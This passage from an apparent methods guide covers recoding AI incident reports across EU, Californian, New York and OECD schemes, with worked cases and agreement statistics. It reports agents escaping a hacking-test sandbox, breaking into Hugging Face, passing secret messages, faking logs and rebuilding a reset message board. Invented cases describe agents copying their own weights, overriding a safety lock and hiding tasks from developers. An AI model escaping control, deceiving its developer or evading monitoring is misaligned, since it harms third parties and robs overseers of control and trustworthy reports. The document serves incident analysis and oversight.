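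EU reports can also contain uncertainty about the cause. A provider may have to report a death when it is only reasonably likely that its system contributed. The draft form includes a declaration that filing it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. The coder should enter "harm" for the outcome and mark the cause as "potential". Entering "hazard" would wrongly suggest doubt about whether anyone died, when the doubt is about the AI system's role.

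### Rights breaches with no American counterpart

The crosswalk codes EU outcome (c), a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, as "none" against every state trigger. It maps the outcome to the OECD harm type "human or fundamental rights", which is broader because it also covers rights outside EU law.

An example in the European Commission's draft guidance shows why the coder should not derive the harm from the trigger alone. In the example, an AI system that decides where to cut electricity uses a proxy for household income and systematically cuts off poorer areas. The provider would report this under the AI Act only because of the discrimination, since other EU laws cover disruptions of the power supply. The coder therefore enters (c) as the trigger but records two harm types, "human or fundamental rights" and "public interest or critical infrastructure". A coder who looked only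 at the trigger would miss the power cuts, and one who chose the trigger based on the power cuts would wrongly enter (b).

A state report that a developer filed for another reason can also mention a rights violation. For example, an agent might escape its operator's control, injure a person and publish their medical records. The coder should enter both the injury and the rights violation. But the number of rights violations in state reports will then depend on how many incidents reported for other reasons also involved one, so analysts should not compare it with the EU's total.

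### Security breaches before anyone is hurt

The EU's trigger for serious cybersecurity breaches is broader than the states' trigger for access to model weights, which applies only when there is death or bodily injury. A link from the EU's trigger to the states' should therefore have the relation "narrower". Converting every EU breach to the state code would record injuries that never happened.

The EU's trigger also combines two events that the common record codes separately. The Code defines "(self-)exfiltration" as the transfer of weights by an outsider, by the model itself, or both. The coder has to use the chain of events to choose between "theft or alteration of a model" and "loss of control", or enter both if an outsider helped the model escape.

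A breach that injures no one may still cause harm. Arnold and Llerena point out that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face imposed a cost on a company that had no part in the test. A coder would enter "harm" and "economic or property" for such a case. If thieves copied a model and the report mentioned no loss to anyone, "other hazard" would be a better outcome code, and the coder could change it if someone later used the stolen model to do damage.

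### Measuring what a crosswalk loses

An analyst can measure how much a value map loses with *conditional entropy*, written H(source | target). It is the average amount of information, in bits, that someone who knows only the new code would still need to recover the original. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The formula is:

H(source | target) = −Σ p(s, t) × log₂ p(s | t)

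Here s is an original code and t is a shared code. The term p(s, t) is the share of all reports that have both, and p(s | t) is the share of reports with shared code t that originally had s. The sum covers every pair that occurs.

Suppose that California receives eight reports, two for each of its four triggers. Four equally likely triggers carry 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. Now suppose that the first three triggers all become "physical harm", while the deception reports get a code of their own:

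| Shared code | Reports | Possible triggers | Bits needed to recover the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 6 | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 |
| Deception without harm | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The average loss is 6/8 × 1.58, or 1.19 bits. The conversion removes about 60% of the original information, and readers can't tell a stolen model from an escaped one. If the record also stores the trigger in its own field, each combination of codes has only one possible source, and the loss is zero.

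The draft EU form loses less information. In a set of eight reports, one for each class of serious incident, the class carries 3 bits per report. If the health report concerns a physical injury, the OECD's harm types merge it with the death report. They also merge the reports of the two kinds of infrastructure disruption. Each merger loses 1 bit for each of its two reports, so the average loss across all eight is 0.5 bits.

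The two mergers lose the same amount of information, although knowing whether someone died is usually far more important than knowing whether a failure affected the management or the operation of a power station. Entropy measures how many distinctions disappear, but people still have to decide which ones they need.

The result also depends on the reports. If seven of the eight Californian reports concerned deception and one concerned a stolen model, the same crosswalk would lose nothing, because only one trigger would map to "physical harm". The next theft or escape could change that. With so few reports, the analyst should also calculate the loss as if every original code were equally common, so that the result doesn't depend on one year's events.

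A crosswalk can have a low loss and still be wrong. A table that turned every "death" into "environmental" and every "harm to environment" into "physical" could have zero loss, because a reader with the table could reverse it. The loss also leaves out the work of choosing between several target codes, which the reverse quantity, H(target | source), estimates. If half of the EU's health reports concern physical harm and half concern psychological harm, a coder needs 1 bit from the text of each report to choose the OECD code. A high H(target | source) is a reason for an authority to budget for people to read the reports, while a high H(source | target) is a reason to add a code or keep another field.

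## Recoding sample reports from start to finish

This section follows three cases through the common record, from the first account to the final codes. The stolen model and the biased hiring system are invented, while the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is real.

### Case 1 (invented): a stolen model and a hospital

On 1 March 2027, a frontier developer discovers that intruders have copied the weights of the model behind its public chatbot. On 12 April, attackers shut down the network of a Belgian hospital for two days. An emergency operation starts hours late, and the patient spends an extra week in intensive care. On 20 April, investigators tell the developer that the attackers used an agent running on the stolen model. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so its deadlines are:

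| What the developer learns | EU, general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: someone has copied the weights | 6 March | No report due | No report due |
| 20 April: the stolen model contributed to an injury | 5 May | 5 May | 23 April |

The AI Office therefore learns of the theft almost seven weeks before either state must be told. (The example omits Illinois, which has the same trigger as the other two states, to save space.) This early warning depends on the developer having signed the Code. A non-signatory could argue that a theft without injury is not a serious incident, because none of the four outcomes in Article 3(49) has occurred. The Code's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure does not apply after the attack, because the hospital got its network back.

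The first report reads: "An unknown party copied our model's weights from a storage server in late February. We have closed the account they used. We have no evidence that anyone has run the copy." The follow-up adds the hospital, the patient and the agent. The codes change as follows:

| Field | After the first report | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Legal trigger | EU: cybersecurity breach | Also EU: harm to health; California and New York: access to weights that results in injury |
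| Outcome | Other hazard | Harm |
| OECD severity | Serious hazard | Serious incident |
| Type of harm | Not yet known | Physical (primary); public interest or critical infrastructure |
| Event | Theft or alteration of a model | No change |
| Cause | No suitable code: "intruders copied the model" | Misuse (potential) |
| System | Does not apply | Agent |
| Stage | Does not apply | No suitable code: "use by thieves" |
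| People injured | 0 | 1 |

The cause is the hardest code to choose. "Misuse" fits the hospital attack better than "attack" because someone used the model to do harm against the developer's intentions. In Hoffmann's list, "attack" means a cyberattack that changed what the system did, and the intruders in this theft changed nothing. The coder marks misuse as a "potential" cause because the attackers might have got into the hospital with another model. The same doubt affects the state trigger, which requires the injury to result from the theft. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could use this doubt to argue that the trigger wasn't met.

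California's form has space for only one incident date, and the developer could reasonably enter either late February or 12 April. If it chose April, an analyst who compared only dates and places would probably count the same event twice, as a European theft in February and an unrelated American incident in April. The coder has to read both descriptions and give all the reports the same event identifier.

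The coder also needs a rule in case the thieves attack a second hospital in June. The coder could keep a single event and add each attack to its sequence, as aviation coders do. The total would then show one theft with two victims. An authority mainly concerned with hospitals could defend counting two attacks, as long as it published the rule.

Some of the most useful details have no code and appear only in the text. These include how the intruders reached the server, how the attackers got past the model's safeguards and why a network failure delayed an operation.

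### Case 2 (real): the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment without direct internet access, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In early July 2026, agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

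**California.** Three of SB 53's four triggers require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the break-in caused none of these. That leaves deception of the developer, which has three conditions. Arnold and Llerena considered each of them in July:

| Condition | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Possible, but nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they did |
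| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | Arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking skills within a closed environment |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The hardest to meet, given the limited financial harm and the lack of injuries |

KQED, by contrast, reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the wording, because the law excludes only tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour.

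On 10 August, a Cal OES official told legislators that the hack fell below the threshold. Later that month, the research organisation METR published an investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to establish, but it remains doubtful that the hack meets the condition about catastrophic risk. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

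No California filing has become public, but outsiders cannot check whether one exists because *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but that contact may not have included a report to Cal OES. The hack may therefore be missing from California's incident count, even though the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over it in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to it (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)).

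Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in under the EU AI Act. Herbosch argues that it did. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the event probably falls outside the reporting duty, because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible was internal and never released.

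The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the European Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The Commission plans to decide case by case. Until it decides, "disputed" is the most accurate entry for the EU trigger.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, but published accounts do not describe this as a formal serious incident report. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, reports that the office judged the documents both companies had volunteered about their incidents to be insufficient and requested more information. The office's powers to demand information and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026, after the break-in (Wilson Sonsini (2026)).

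It is easy to confuse this disclosure with what OpenAI submitted about other events:

| Event | What the EU is known to have received |
|---|---|
| Agents take over a German wiki, spring 2026 | An incident report, confirmed by the Commission |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | A disclosure, with no formal report publicly confirmed |
| The RubyGems incident | No formal report when Euractiv asked, though the AI Office knew of the incident |

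The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports the Commission's confirmation about the wiki. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission would not say when OpenAI filed the report, and nobody has specified which obligation it was meant to meet. The OECD's AIM database covers the wiki and Hugging Face in one record, so an analyst relying on it could easily attach the wiki report to the wrong event.

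Reports may also exist under other laws. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains that a personal data breach is reportable in the EU and the UK even if no human carried out the attack. If the agents reached personal data, a privacy regulator could hold a report from Hugging Face, the victim, that no AI authority has seen.

**The common record.** Without a public filing, a coder has to work from company statements, outside investigations and the press:

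| Field | Entry | Basis or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Voluntary disclosure and press | Belongs in a separate column from legal reports |
| Legal trigger | EU: disputed. California: none, according to Cal OES | Deception is arguable after METR's findings |
| Date of event | Early July (escape); 11 July (intrusion) | The AI Incident Database inferred the second date |
| Date aware | May (detection); 16–21 July (knowledge of the models' role) | See below |
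| Outcome | Harm | The intrusion imposed costs on other companies |
| Type of harm | Economic or property | Add a rights code if investigators confirm a breach of personal data |
| Event | Loss of control; deception of the developer | The coder adds deception after METR's report |
| Cause | AI failure (known); failure of human oversight (known) | Oversight rests on OpenAI's own account |
| System | Agent | |
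| Stage | Test or research | |

The awareness date needs two entries because the accounts seem to conflict. OpenAI said that it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. But OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed several warnings in the weeks before, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Mission Local reports that the company detected irregular activity in May. These accounts can be true together if the staff who saw the early signs did not connect them with Hugging Face. A single "date aware" field would make OpenAI look either blameless or two months late, depending on which date the coder chose.

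The same warnings are the reason for the second cause code. Küsters adds that OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents' coordination, which staff discovered through an unrelated outage. METR's investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the record should list the developer as the source of the information about this cause.

The AI Incident Database records the event as *Incident 1604*. It attaches 12 articles and statements to that one incident, so more press coverage doesn't raise the incident count. The entry also has dated notes for later findings. It lists only OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties, but one of the attached articles reports that the agents also compromised a customer of another company, Modal Labs. A victim count based on the coded field would miss that customer.

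Much of what made the break-in alarming is in the report's text but not in its codes. About 700 agents took part and shared their methods on a message board they had made. OpenAI found and reset the board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, according to Küsters. A single agent that got out of a test by accident would receive the same codes, "agent" and "loss of control".

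### Case 3 (invented): a hiring system that discriminates

A small Dutch company starts selling a tool that ranks job applicants in January 2028, after the EU's rules for such systems take effect. In June, an employer notices that applicants from two districts, where many residents belong to an ethnic minority, get lower scores than others with the same experience. The employer tells the provider and the authorities within 24 hours, as the Commission expects in its draft guidance.

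The provider's report reads: "Our tool ranked 4,000 applicants for one employer between January and June. It gave lower scores to people from two districts. We have suspended it and are examining the training data." The provider selects the class for fundamental rights on the EU form. The coder enters:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Legal trigger | EU high-risk systems, outcome (c) |
| Outcome | Harm |
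| Type of harm | Human or fundamental rights; narrower code "discrimination" |
| Event | Error |
| Cause | AI failure (potential) |
| System | Decision system |
| Stage | Public use |
| People affected | Not yet known; the tool ranked 4,000 |

"Error" is the better code for this event, because the provider never intended the tool to penalise people for where they live. A second coder might still choose "normal operation", because the software did what it had learned to do. The coders need a written rule, or similar hiring cases will end up under different codes.

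The number of people affected is also uncertain. The draft EU form has a field for affected *users*, but the user of this tool is the employer, so a provider could correctly enter "1". The other figure, 4,000, is too high a count of victims, because most applicants may have lived elsewhere. The coder should keep both figures, note what each one counts, and wait for the follow-up. The coder should be equally cautious about economic harm, because some applicants probably lost a job they would otherwise have got, but the report mentions only lower scores.

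The provider has 15 days to report. If the tool had discriminated in several member states, the case might count as a widespread infringement, which must be reported within two days. Two nearly identical failures could therefore have very different deadlines, and an analyst who compared reporting delays without accounting for what triggered each deadline might think one provider was slow.

If the provider retrains the tool immediately, it could destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the draft guidance warns against overwriting datasets or altering log files before an investigation. If the provider did either, the cause might stay "potential" permanently.

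The state laws do not cover discrimination, and the tool runs on the provider's own small model, so a joint table should show "not reportable" in every column except the one for high-risk systems. The ethnic group and the role of the applicants' addresses appear only in the text descriptions, so an analyst looking for other systems that discriminate by district would have to search those.

### Twelve invented reports counted three ways

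Suppose that in 2029, with all the rules in force, authorities receive 12 reports about eight events. Each authority listed in the table for an event received one report of it. "EU models" means the EU regime for general-purpose models.

| Event | Reported under | Legal trigger | Outcome | System and stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring system marks down applicants from an ethnic minority | EU high-risk | Breach of rights | Harm | Decision system, public use |
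| An exam-marking system marks down pupils with dyslexia | EU high-risk | Breach of rights | Harm | Decision system, public use |
| A toy robot's safety sensor fails, and the robot permanently damages a child's eye | EU high-risk | Harm to health | Harm | Robot, public use |
| A chatbot gives wrong advice about drugs, and the user dies | EU models | Death | Harm | Chatbot, public use |
| An agent copies its own weights to an outside server | EU models | Cybersecurity breach | Other hazard | Agent, internal use |
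| An agent overrides a safety lock in its developer's laboratory, and a technician goes to hospital with burns | EU models, California, New York | Harm to health; loss of control | Harm | Agent, internal use |
| An agent edits its activity log to hide a forbidden task | California, New York | Deception | Other hazard | Agent, internal use |
| An agent gives its developer false results from tests of another model | California, New York | Deception | Other hazard | Agent, internal use |

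An analyst could count these reports in three ways:

| Method | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By source label | Reports | 6 "serious incidents" and 6 "critical safety incidents" |
| After a careless merge on severity | Reports | 6 serious incidents in the EU and 6 disasters in the United States |
| By facet, with legal triggers kept | Events | 4 agents in internal use; 2 decision systems, 1 robot and 1 chatbot in public use |

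The count by source label is accurate but nearly useless. The labels come from different laws, so the equal totals are a coincidence.

In the careless merge, the analyst puts every report on the OECD's severity scale. "Serious incident" has an obvious match. "Critical" sounds worse than "serious", so the analyst converts every critical safety incident to the next level up, "disaster". Half of the reports are now labeled disasters, all of them American, and a newspaper could conclude that AI fails far more dangerously in the United States than in Europe.

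That pattern is false. The six American reports describe only three events. Two harmed nobody, and the third injured one technician. The only death is in the EU's files. The EU also received a report of the technician's injury and called it a serious incident, so the merge gives one accident two severities.

The count by facet shows that half of the events involve an agent that its own developer was using internally. The AI Office has reports of two of these events, and California and New York each have reports of three. Only the combined record includes all four. The counts by source label and by severity don't show this pattern, because the source labels split the reports between "serious" and "critical", and the severity scale doesn't record the kind of system or where it was in use.

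The legal triggers limit how far this result can be trusted. Both deception cases come from the states because the EU's rules would not normally cover them, and European developers may have had just as many. The laboratory accident is the only one of the eight events that both the EU and the states required developers to report. The figure of "half" is also not an estimate of the share of all AI incidents that involve internal agents, because these laws leave out so many other incidents.

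Four cases are still enough to justify reading the descriptions more closely. If the descriptions showed that all four agents could change their own activity logs, the authorities could warn other developers about that weakness, even though it has no code yet.

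## Checking that codes are consistent and meaning has survived

Two careful people can choose different codes for the same incident report, as in the earlier hiring case, so a count can depend on who coded the reports. An authority can measure how often this happens by having two people code the same reports separately. It needs other tests for lost meaning, because two coders can agree on codes that leave out the most important part of a report.

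### From a codebook to revised codes

The work starts with a *codebook*, a document that defines each code and explains where it stops. An entry for "deception of the developer" might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | A model hides or falsifies information in a way that helps it get around its developer's controls or monitoring |
| Include | An agent edits its activity log to hide a forbidden task |
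| Exclude | A model is wrong about its own work, and nothing suggests concealment: enter "error" |
| Borderline case | A model reports a failed test as passed: enter "error" unless the report describes signs of concealment, such as an altered log |

Two people then code the same reports without seeing each other's choices, and mark the passage that supports each code. If the second person can see the first person's codes, their work is a review and does not measure agreement. The second reviewer of the Agent Incident Registry saw the existing labels on all 487 records, so Kumar and colleagues rightly reported no agreement figure.

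The coders calculate their agreement before they discuss anything. Then, in *adjudication*, they reread the reports they disagreed on and settle each code, with a third person deciding if they cannot. They should also write down why they disagreed. If one of them made a slip, they only need to correct it, but if the rule was unclear, they need to revise the codebook. If the report itself was vague, the right code may be "unknown", because a clearer rule would not provide the missing information.

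*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes this procedure for 156 failures in services that run AI models. Two raters coded about a fifth of the incidents with a draft rulebook that had four kinds of root cause, then reconciled their differences and revised the rules. Five engineers coded about 31 incidents each, and a second round of coding on a sample of 31 matched the first about 90% of the time. This agreement is high, but four broad causes of technical faults are easier to apply than most codes for harm.

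A revised rule needs a test on new reports. Coders who have just discussed ten reports will probably agree on those ten, even if the new wording is no clearer than the old.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Suppose two coders judge whether each of 40 reports describes deception of the developer:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 2 | 2 |
| **Coder A: no** | 2 | 34 |

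They agree on 36 of the 40 reports, or 90%. But someone who answered "no" for every report without reading any would also have agreed with Coder A on 36.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each coder said "yes" to 4 of the 40 reports, or 10%. If they had answered at random at that rate, both would have said "yes" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "no" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so Pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

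A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly called "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". If the code had been common, with both coders marking yes on 18 reports, both marking no on 18, and the same four disagreements, they would still have agreed on 90% of the reports, but kappa would have been 0.80.

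*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here 4 out of 40, or 0.10. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the answers. The 80 answers include 8 yeses and 72 noes, so two answers drawn at random would differ 18.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 / 0.182, or 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

Alpha is more useful when there are several coders, when some have skipped reports, or when the codes form a scale. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used it for scores that 16 volunteers gave to published evaluations of AI models, because the pairs of volunteers changed from item to item. Alpha was 0.75 on one set of 140 items and 0.83 on another of 250. Across both sets, the volunteers gave identical scores 85% of the time and came within one point of each other 96% of the time. Severity codes also need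 a measure that accounts for the size of each disagreement, since confusing "incident" with "serious incident" is a smaller mistake than confusing "hazard" with "disaster". Alpha can do this, and so can a weighted version of kappa when there are two coders.

### Why rare codes give unstable figures

In the example, kappa depends heavily on single reports. It would have been 0.63 if both coders had said "yes" to one of the four reports they disagreed on, and 0.22 if they had disagreed on one of the two they both coded "yes". A simple approximation gives a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.96, so the test hardly narrows down how reliable the code is. The percentage agreement changes less, but only because most of it comes from the 34 easy noes.

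It is better to publish the whole two-by-two table, with an interval for kappa and separate agreement figures for "yes" and "no". The coders gave 8 yeses between them, and 4 of these matched, so their agreement on "yes" was 50%. Their agreement on "no" was 94%. These figures show that the coders rarely disagreed about ordinary reports but often disagreed about possible deception.

Testers can also add likely cases of a rare code to the sample. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used 32 codes to classify how organisations and authorities responded to AI incidents. They chose a test sample of 300 records in which most codes appeared at least 10 times. Kappa between two people was 0.76 across all the codes but 0.17 for "Conflict of Interest Protections", so a high overall figure can hide a code that people apply inconsistently. Because such a sample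 has a larger share of rare cases than ordinary files do, testers should not present its kappa as the figure for everyday coding.

The laws on AI incidents may produce only a dozen reports a year, so an authority can have two people code every one. The coders can practise on public incidents first.

Disagreements matter most when they change a published result, and a policymaker can use the range of possible results more easily than a kappa. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 records in which the AI's role was debatable. Among the records in which an agent acted, 33% involved real harm. Resolving every debatable case one way would lower that share to 27%, and resolving them all the other way would raise it to 42%.

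### How well people and language models agree on AI incidents

Most of the published tests compare people with language models, and several also compare people with each other.

In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified 10 incidents under five taxonomies, then agreed on a consensus label for each rating. The team compared eight language models' ratings with that consensus. Mengesha and colleagues tested whether a small, older model, claude-3.5-haiku, could pick out the incidents that fitted two of their SORT questions, one about injuries from self-driving vehicles and one about chatbots.

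Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, had Claude Opus 5.5 code 9,001 incidents for the type of risk, who was harmed and which company was responsible. They wrote the codebook before coding began and required the model to give a supporting quotation for every label.

Two other papers tested narrower questions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) examined whether people had relied too much on AI. It compared the unanimous label of several models with the judgement of one author who had not seen the models' votes. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) had a model identify the work tasks involved in each incident.

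| Study | What they coded | Size of test | Kappa, person and person | Kappa, model and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Severity of harm | 10 incidents, 10 ratings each | 0.31 (weighted) | Several models matched or beat 0.31 |
| MIT | Risk level under the EU AI Act | 10 incidents | 0.56 (weighted) | Below 0 for four of eight models |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Match with question on vehicles | 3 people | 0.56 | 0.69 |
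| Mengesha and colleagues | Match with question on chatbots | 4 people | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Responses to incidents | 300 records | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 (GPT-5-mini) |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Root cause of service failures | 31 incidents | 0.89 | Not tested |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Risk, people harmed, company | 100 incidents | Not tested | 0.92 |
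| *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* | Work tasks involved | 100 incidents | Not given | 0.76 |
| *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* | Overreliance, yes or no | 100 incidents | Not tested | 0.53 |

Human reviewers agreed least on severity, which newspapers and politicians are especially likely to compare between countries. The MIT reviewers had the same instructions and documents, so authorities working in different languages under different laws could easily agree less. Published comparisons of severity therefore need more double coding than comparisons of root causes.

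Some of the comparisons behind the models' apparently strong results favour the models. MIT compared its two reviewers with each other before any discussion, but compared the models with the consensus the reviewers reached afterwards. Discussion removes slips, so the consensus is easier to match than one person's first answers. Popchanovska and colleagues compared a model with each of two people separately, which is fairer, and the model still agreed with each person more than the two people agreed with each other. However, the model and both people worked from the names of the codes without definitions, so the test measured whether they understood the names in the same way, not whether they followed the codebook.

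In the study of workplace incidents, the researchers began by marking whether they agreed with the model's answers, so the score of 0.76 does not come from a blind comparison. Mengesha and colleagues call their test a sanity check. One rater agreed perfectly with the model on chatbots, and the team suspects that the model's labels had leaked during the rating. Their overall scores also obscure weaker agreement on whether the harmful event had occurred in vehicle incidents, where the model's kappa with people was only 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people.

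Clearer instructions can improve a model's coding considerably. After the poor results on the EU AI Act, the MIT team had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' errors and propose five clarifications. With all five added to the instructions, Opus 4.6 reached the level of human agreement on all five taxonomies. But the team tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents that had prompted them, and reclassifying one incident can change the percentage of exact matches by 10 points. MIT plans to keep a separate set of incidents for later tests.

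A model can also give the same report different codes on different runs. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 was consistent 94% of the time on average and Haiku 4.5 69%. An authority that uses a model should run it more than once and have a person check any report whose codes differ between runs.

Models have improved at this work. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people tagged five incidents. On average, any two of them shared 71% of the tags that either had used, while ChatGPT's overlap with people was about 55%. Popchanovska and colleagues set a larger and different task, where the overlap was 66% between the two people, and 76% and 81% between GPT-5-mini and each person.

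Two of the best-known databases offer less evidence about their codes. The OECD's methodology page for AIM gives no accuracy or agreement figures. AIM's majority vote among news articles is a weak check because the same models label every article and several articles may repeat one agency's story. AIM publishes a machine-written reason for each label, which can help readers spot individual mistakes. In the AI Incident Database, the GMF labels "known" and "potential" record how confident the annotators were, but don't test whether someone else would choose the same code.

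### When coders agree on the wrong code

As with MedDRA, coders can agree on a wrong code. They may share a misunderstanding, and two models from one company may have learned the same mistakes. Allmendinger and colleagues used a second Claude model to check the first. The two agreed closely on the type of risk (kappa 0.88 to 0.90), but a person's independent reading is better evidence that the codes are right.

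Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, measured correctness more directly. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents, mostly software vulnerabilities, into 20 categories. A reviewer judged 1,200 of them from the text alone, then looked at the models' votes and made a final decision. The results, combined with 323 further checks, gave two measures for the categories:

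- *Precision* is the share of reports with a code that really belong there.
- *Recall* is the share of reports that belong there and actually received the code.

Precision was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model reads. It was 13% for weaknesses in the databases that AI applications use to search text by meaning, so about seven out of eight incidents assigned to that category belonged elsewhere. The models also reproduced only 26% of the labels in a separate set of 46 incidents involving AI agents.

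An analyst can use precision and recall to correct a count:

corrected count = reported count × precision / recall

Suppose a model labels 100 reports as deception, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. About 60 of those reports actually describe deception, and they make up three-quarters of all the reports that do, so the corrected count is 80. Lambros and Wilson used a more elaborate model whose results also reflect the uncertainty in precision and recall. They checked precision directly only for security incidents, so they had to rely on an assumption for the 342 news-based reports of other harms.

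A total can also be correct when individual codes are wrong. In the study of overreliance, the model and the human coder each found 37 cases among 100 incidents, but they agreed on only 26. (The paper also describes half the sample as labelled overreliance by the models, which does not fit the figure of 37.) The total would have been safe to publish, but anyone who used the model's codes to choose cases to investigate would have picked 11 that the human coder rejected and missed 11 that the human coder found.

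Mistakes can enter before coding starts. Popchanovska and colleagues had a model extract the responses described in each news article, and the coders saw only the extracted list. One article about ChatGPT falsely calling a Norwegian man a murderer also mentioned that Apple had suspended a different AI tool, and the record received a code for restricting the system. Two coders working from the same list could easily have agreed on that code. At least one checker therefore needs to read the original report.

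A coder can follow a report accurately and still record something that never happened, because the report itself may be wrong. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects public allegations and does not independently decide whether every factual claim is true (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). Coders should be able to mark an entry as alleged, and should recheck it if a court or investigator reaches a finding.

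### Tests for lost meaning

The first test is to hide the legal trigger and ask a second person to work it out from the other codes. That person knows which authority received the report and has the text of the law, but cannot read the description. The trigger is a useful test because its answer is already on file. These invented records show what can go wrong:

| Codes the second person sees | Best answer | Missing detail |
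|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model; harm; physical; error; chatbot; public use | Death or harm to health | Whether anyone died |
| California; harm; physical; loss of control; agent; internal use | Loss of control | The number of victims, since more than 50 could also mean a catastrophic risk |
| California; harm; physical; normal operation; misuse; chatbot; public use | Catastrophic risk, by elimination | What the model helped someone do |
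| EU, general-purpose model; other hazard; theft or alteration of a model | Cybersecurity breach | None |

The first record needs separate codes for death and injury, and the second needs the number of victims. This test also detects codes that people misread, which the entropy calculation in the section on crosswalks misses because it assumes a reader who makes no mistakes. If many answers are wrong, the common record has probably lost other details too, including some that no separate field preserves.

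In another test, two analysts answer the same question, one from the original reports and the other from the recoded records. Someone should write the questions before the coding starts, so that nobody picks only those the codes can answer. For the eight invented events in the previous section, both analysts would find four agents in internal use. If asked how many agents could change their own activity logs, the analyst using the recoded records would have to answer "cannot tell". That is inconvenient but safer than a confident wrong answer, because the analyst knows to go back to the original reports.

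Broad codes can make companies seem more open about AI risks than narrow codes do. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies' filings with the US financial regulator had mentioned the type of risk behind 1,901 AI incidents. With 24 types of risk, the companies had never disclosed the relevant one in 50% of cases. The figure fell to 42% with seven broad domains, and to 26% if a mention of any AI harm counted, although the incidents and filings were the same each time.

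Testers should also check that the record states each claim with the same certainty as the report. Popchanovska and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check 375 extracted statements against the original articles, and it judged 325 of them (87%) faithful. Most of the others had lost a qualification such as "allegedly", or the name of the person making the claim. In an incident record, the same omissions could make a cause that a company only suspects look established.

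Finally, maintainers should track the share of reports coded "other" or "no suitable code", separately for each field and law. A rising share can mean that the code list is out of date, but a low share does not prove that the codes fit. In Popchanovska and colleagues' data, only 67 of 6,893 records (1%) had no code except "other". Yet the model coded one of the remaining records as "denial", although it described a company executive thanking a protester and staff removing an engineer from the hall. With only 12 reports a year, one more "other" raises the share by eight percentage points, so reading those reports is more useful than watching the percentage.

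### Warning signs and remedies

| Warning sign | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement is 90% or more, but kappa is low | The code is rare, and the easy noes dominate | Publish the two-by-two table and test more likely cases |
| One coder uses a code much more often than the other | They draw its boundary in different places | Compare the disputed reports and add an exclusion or example to the codebook |
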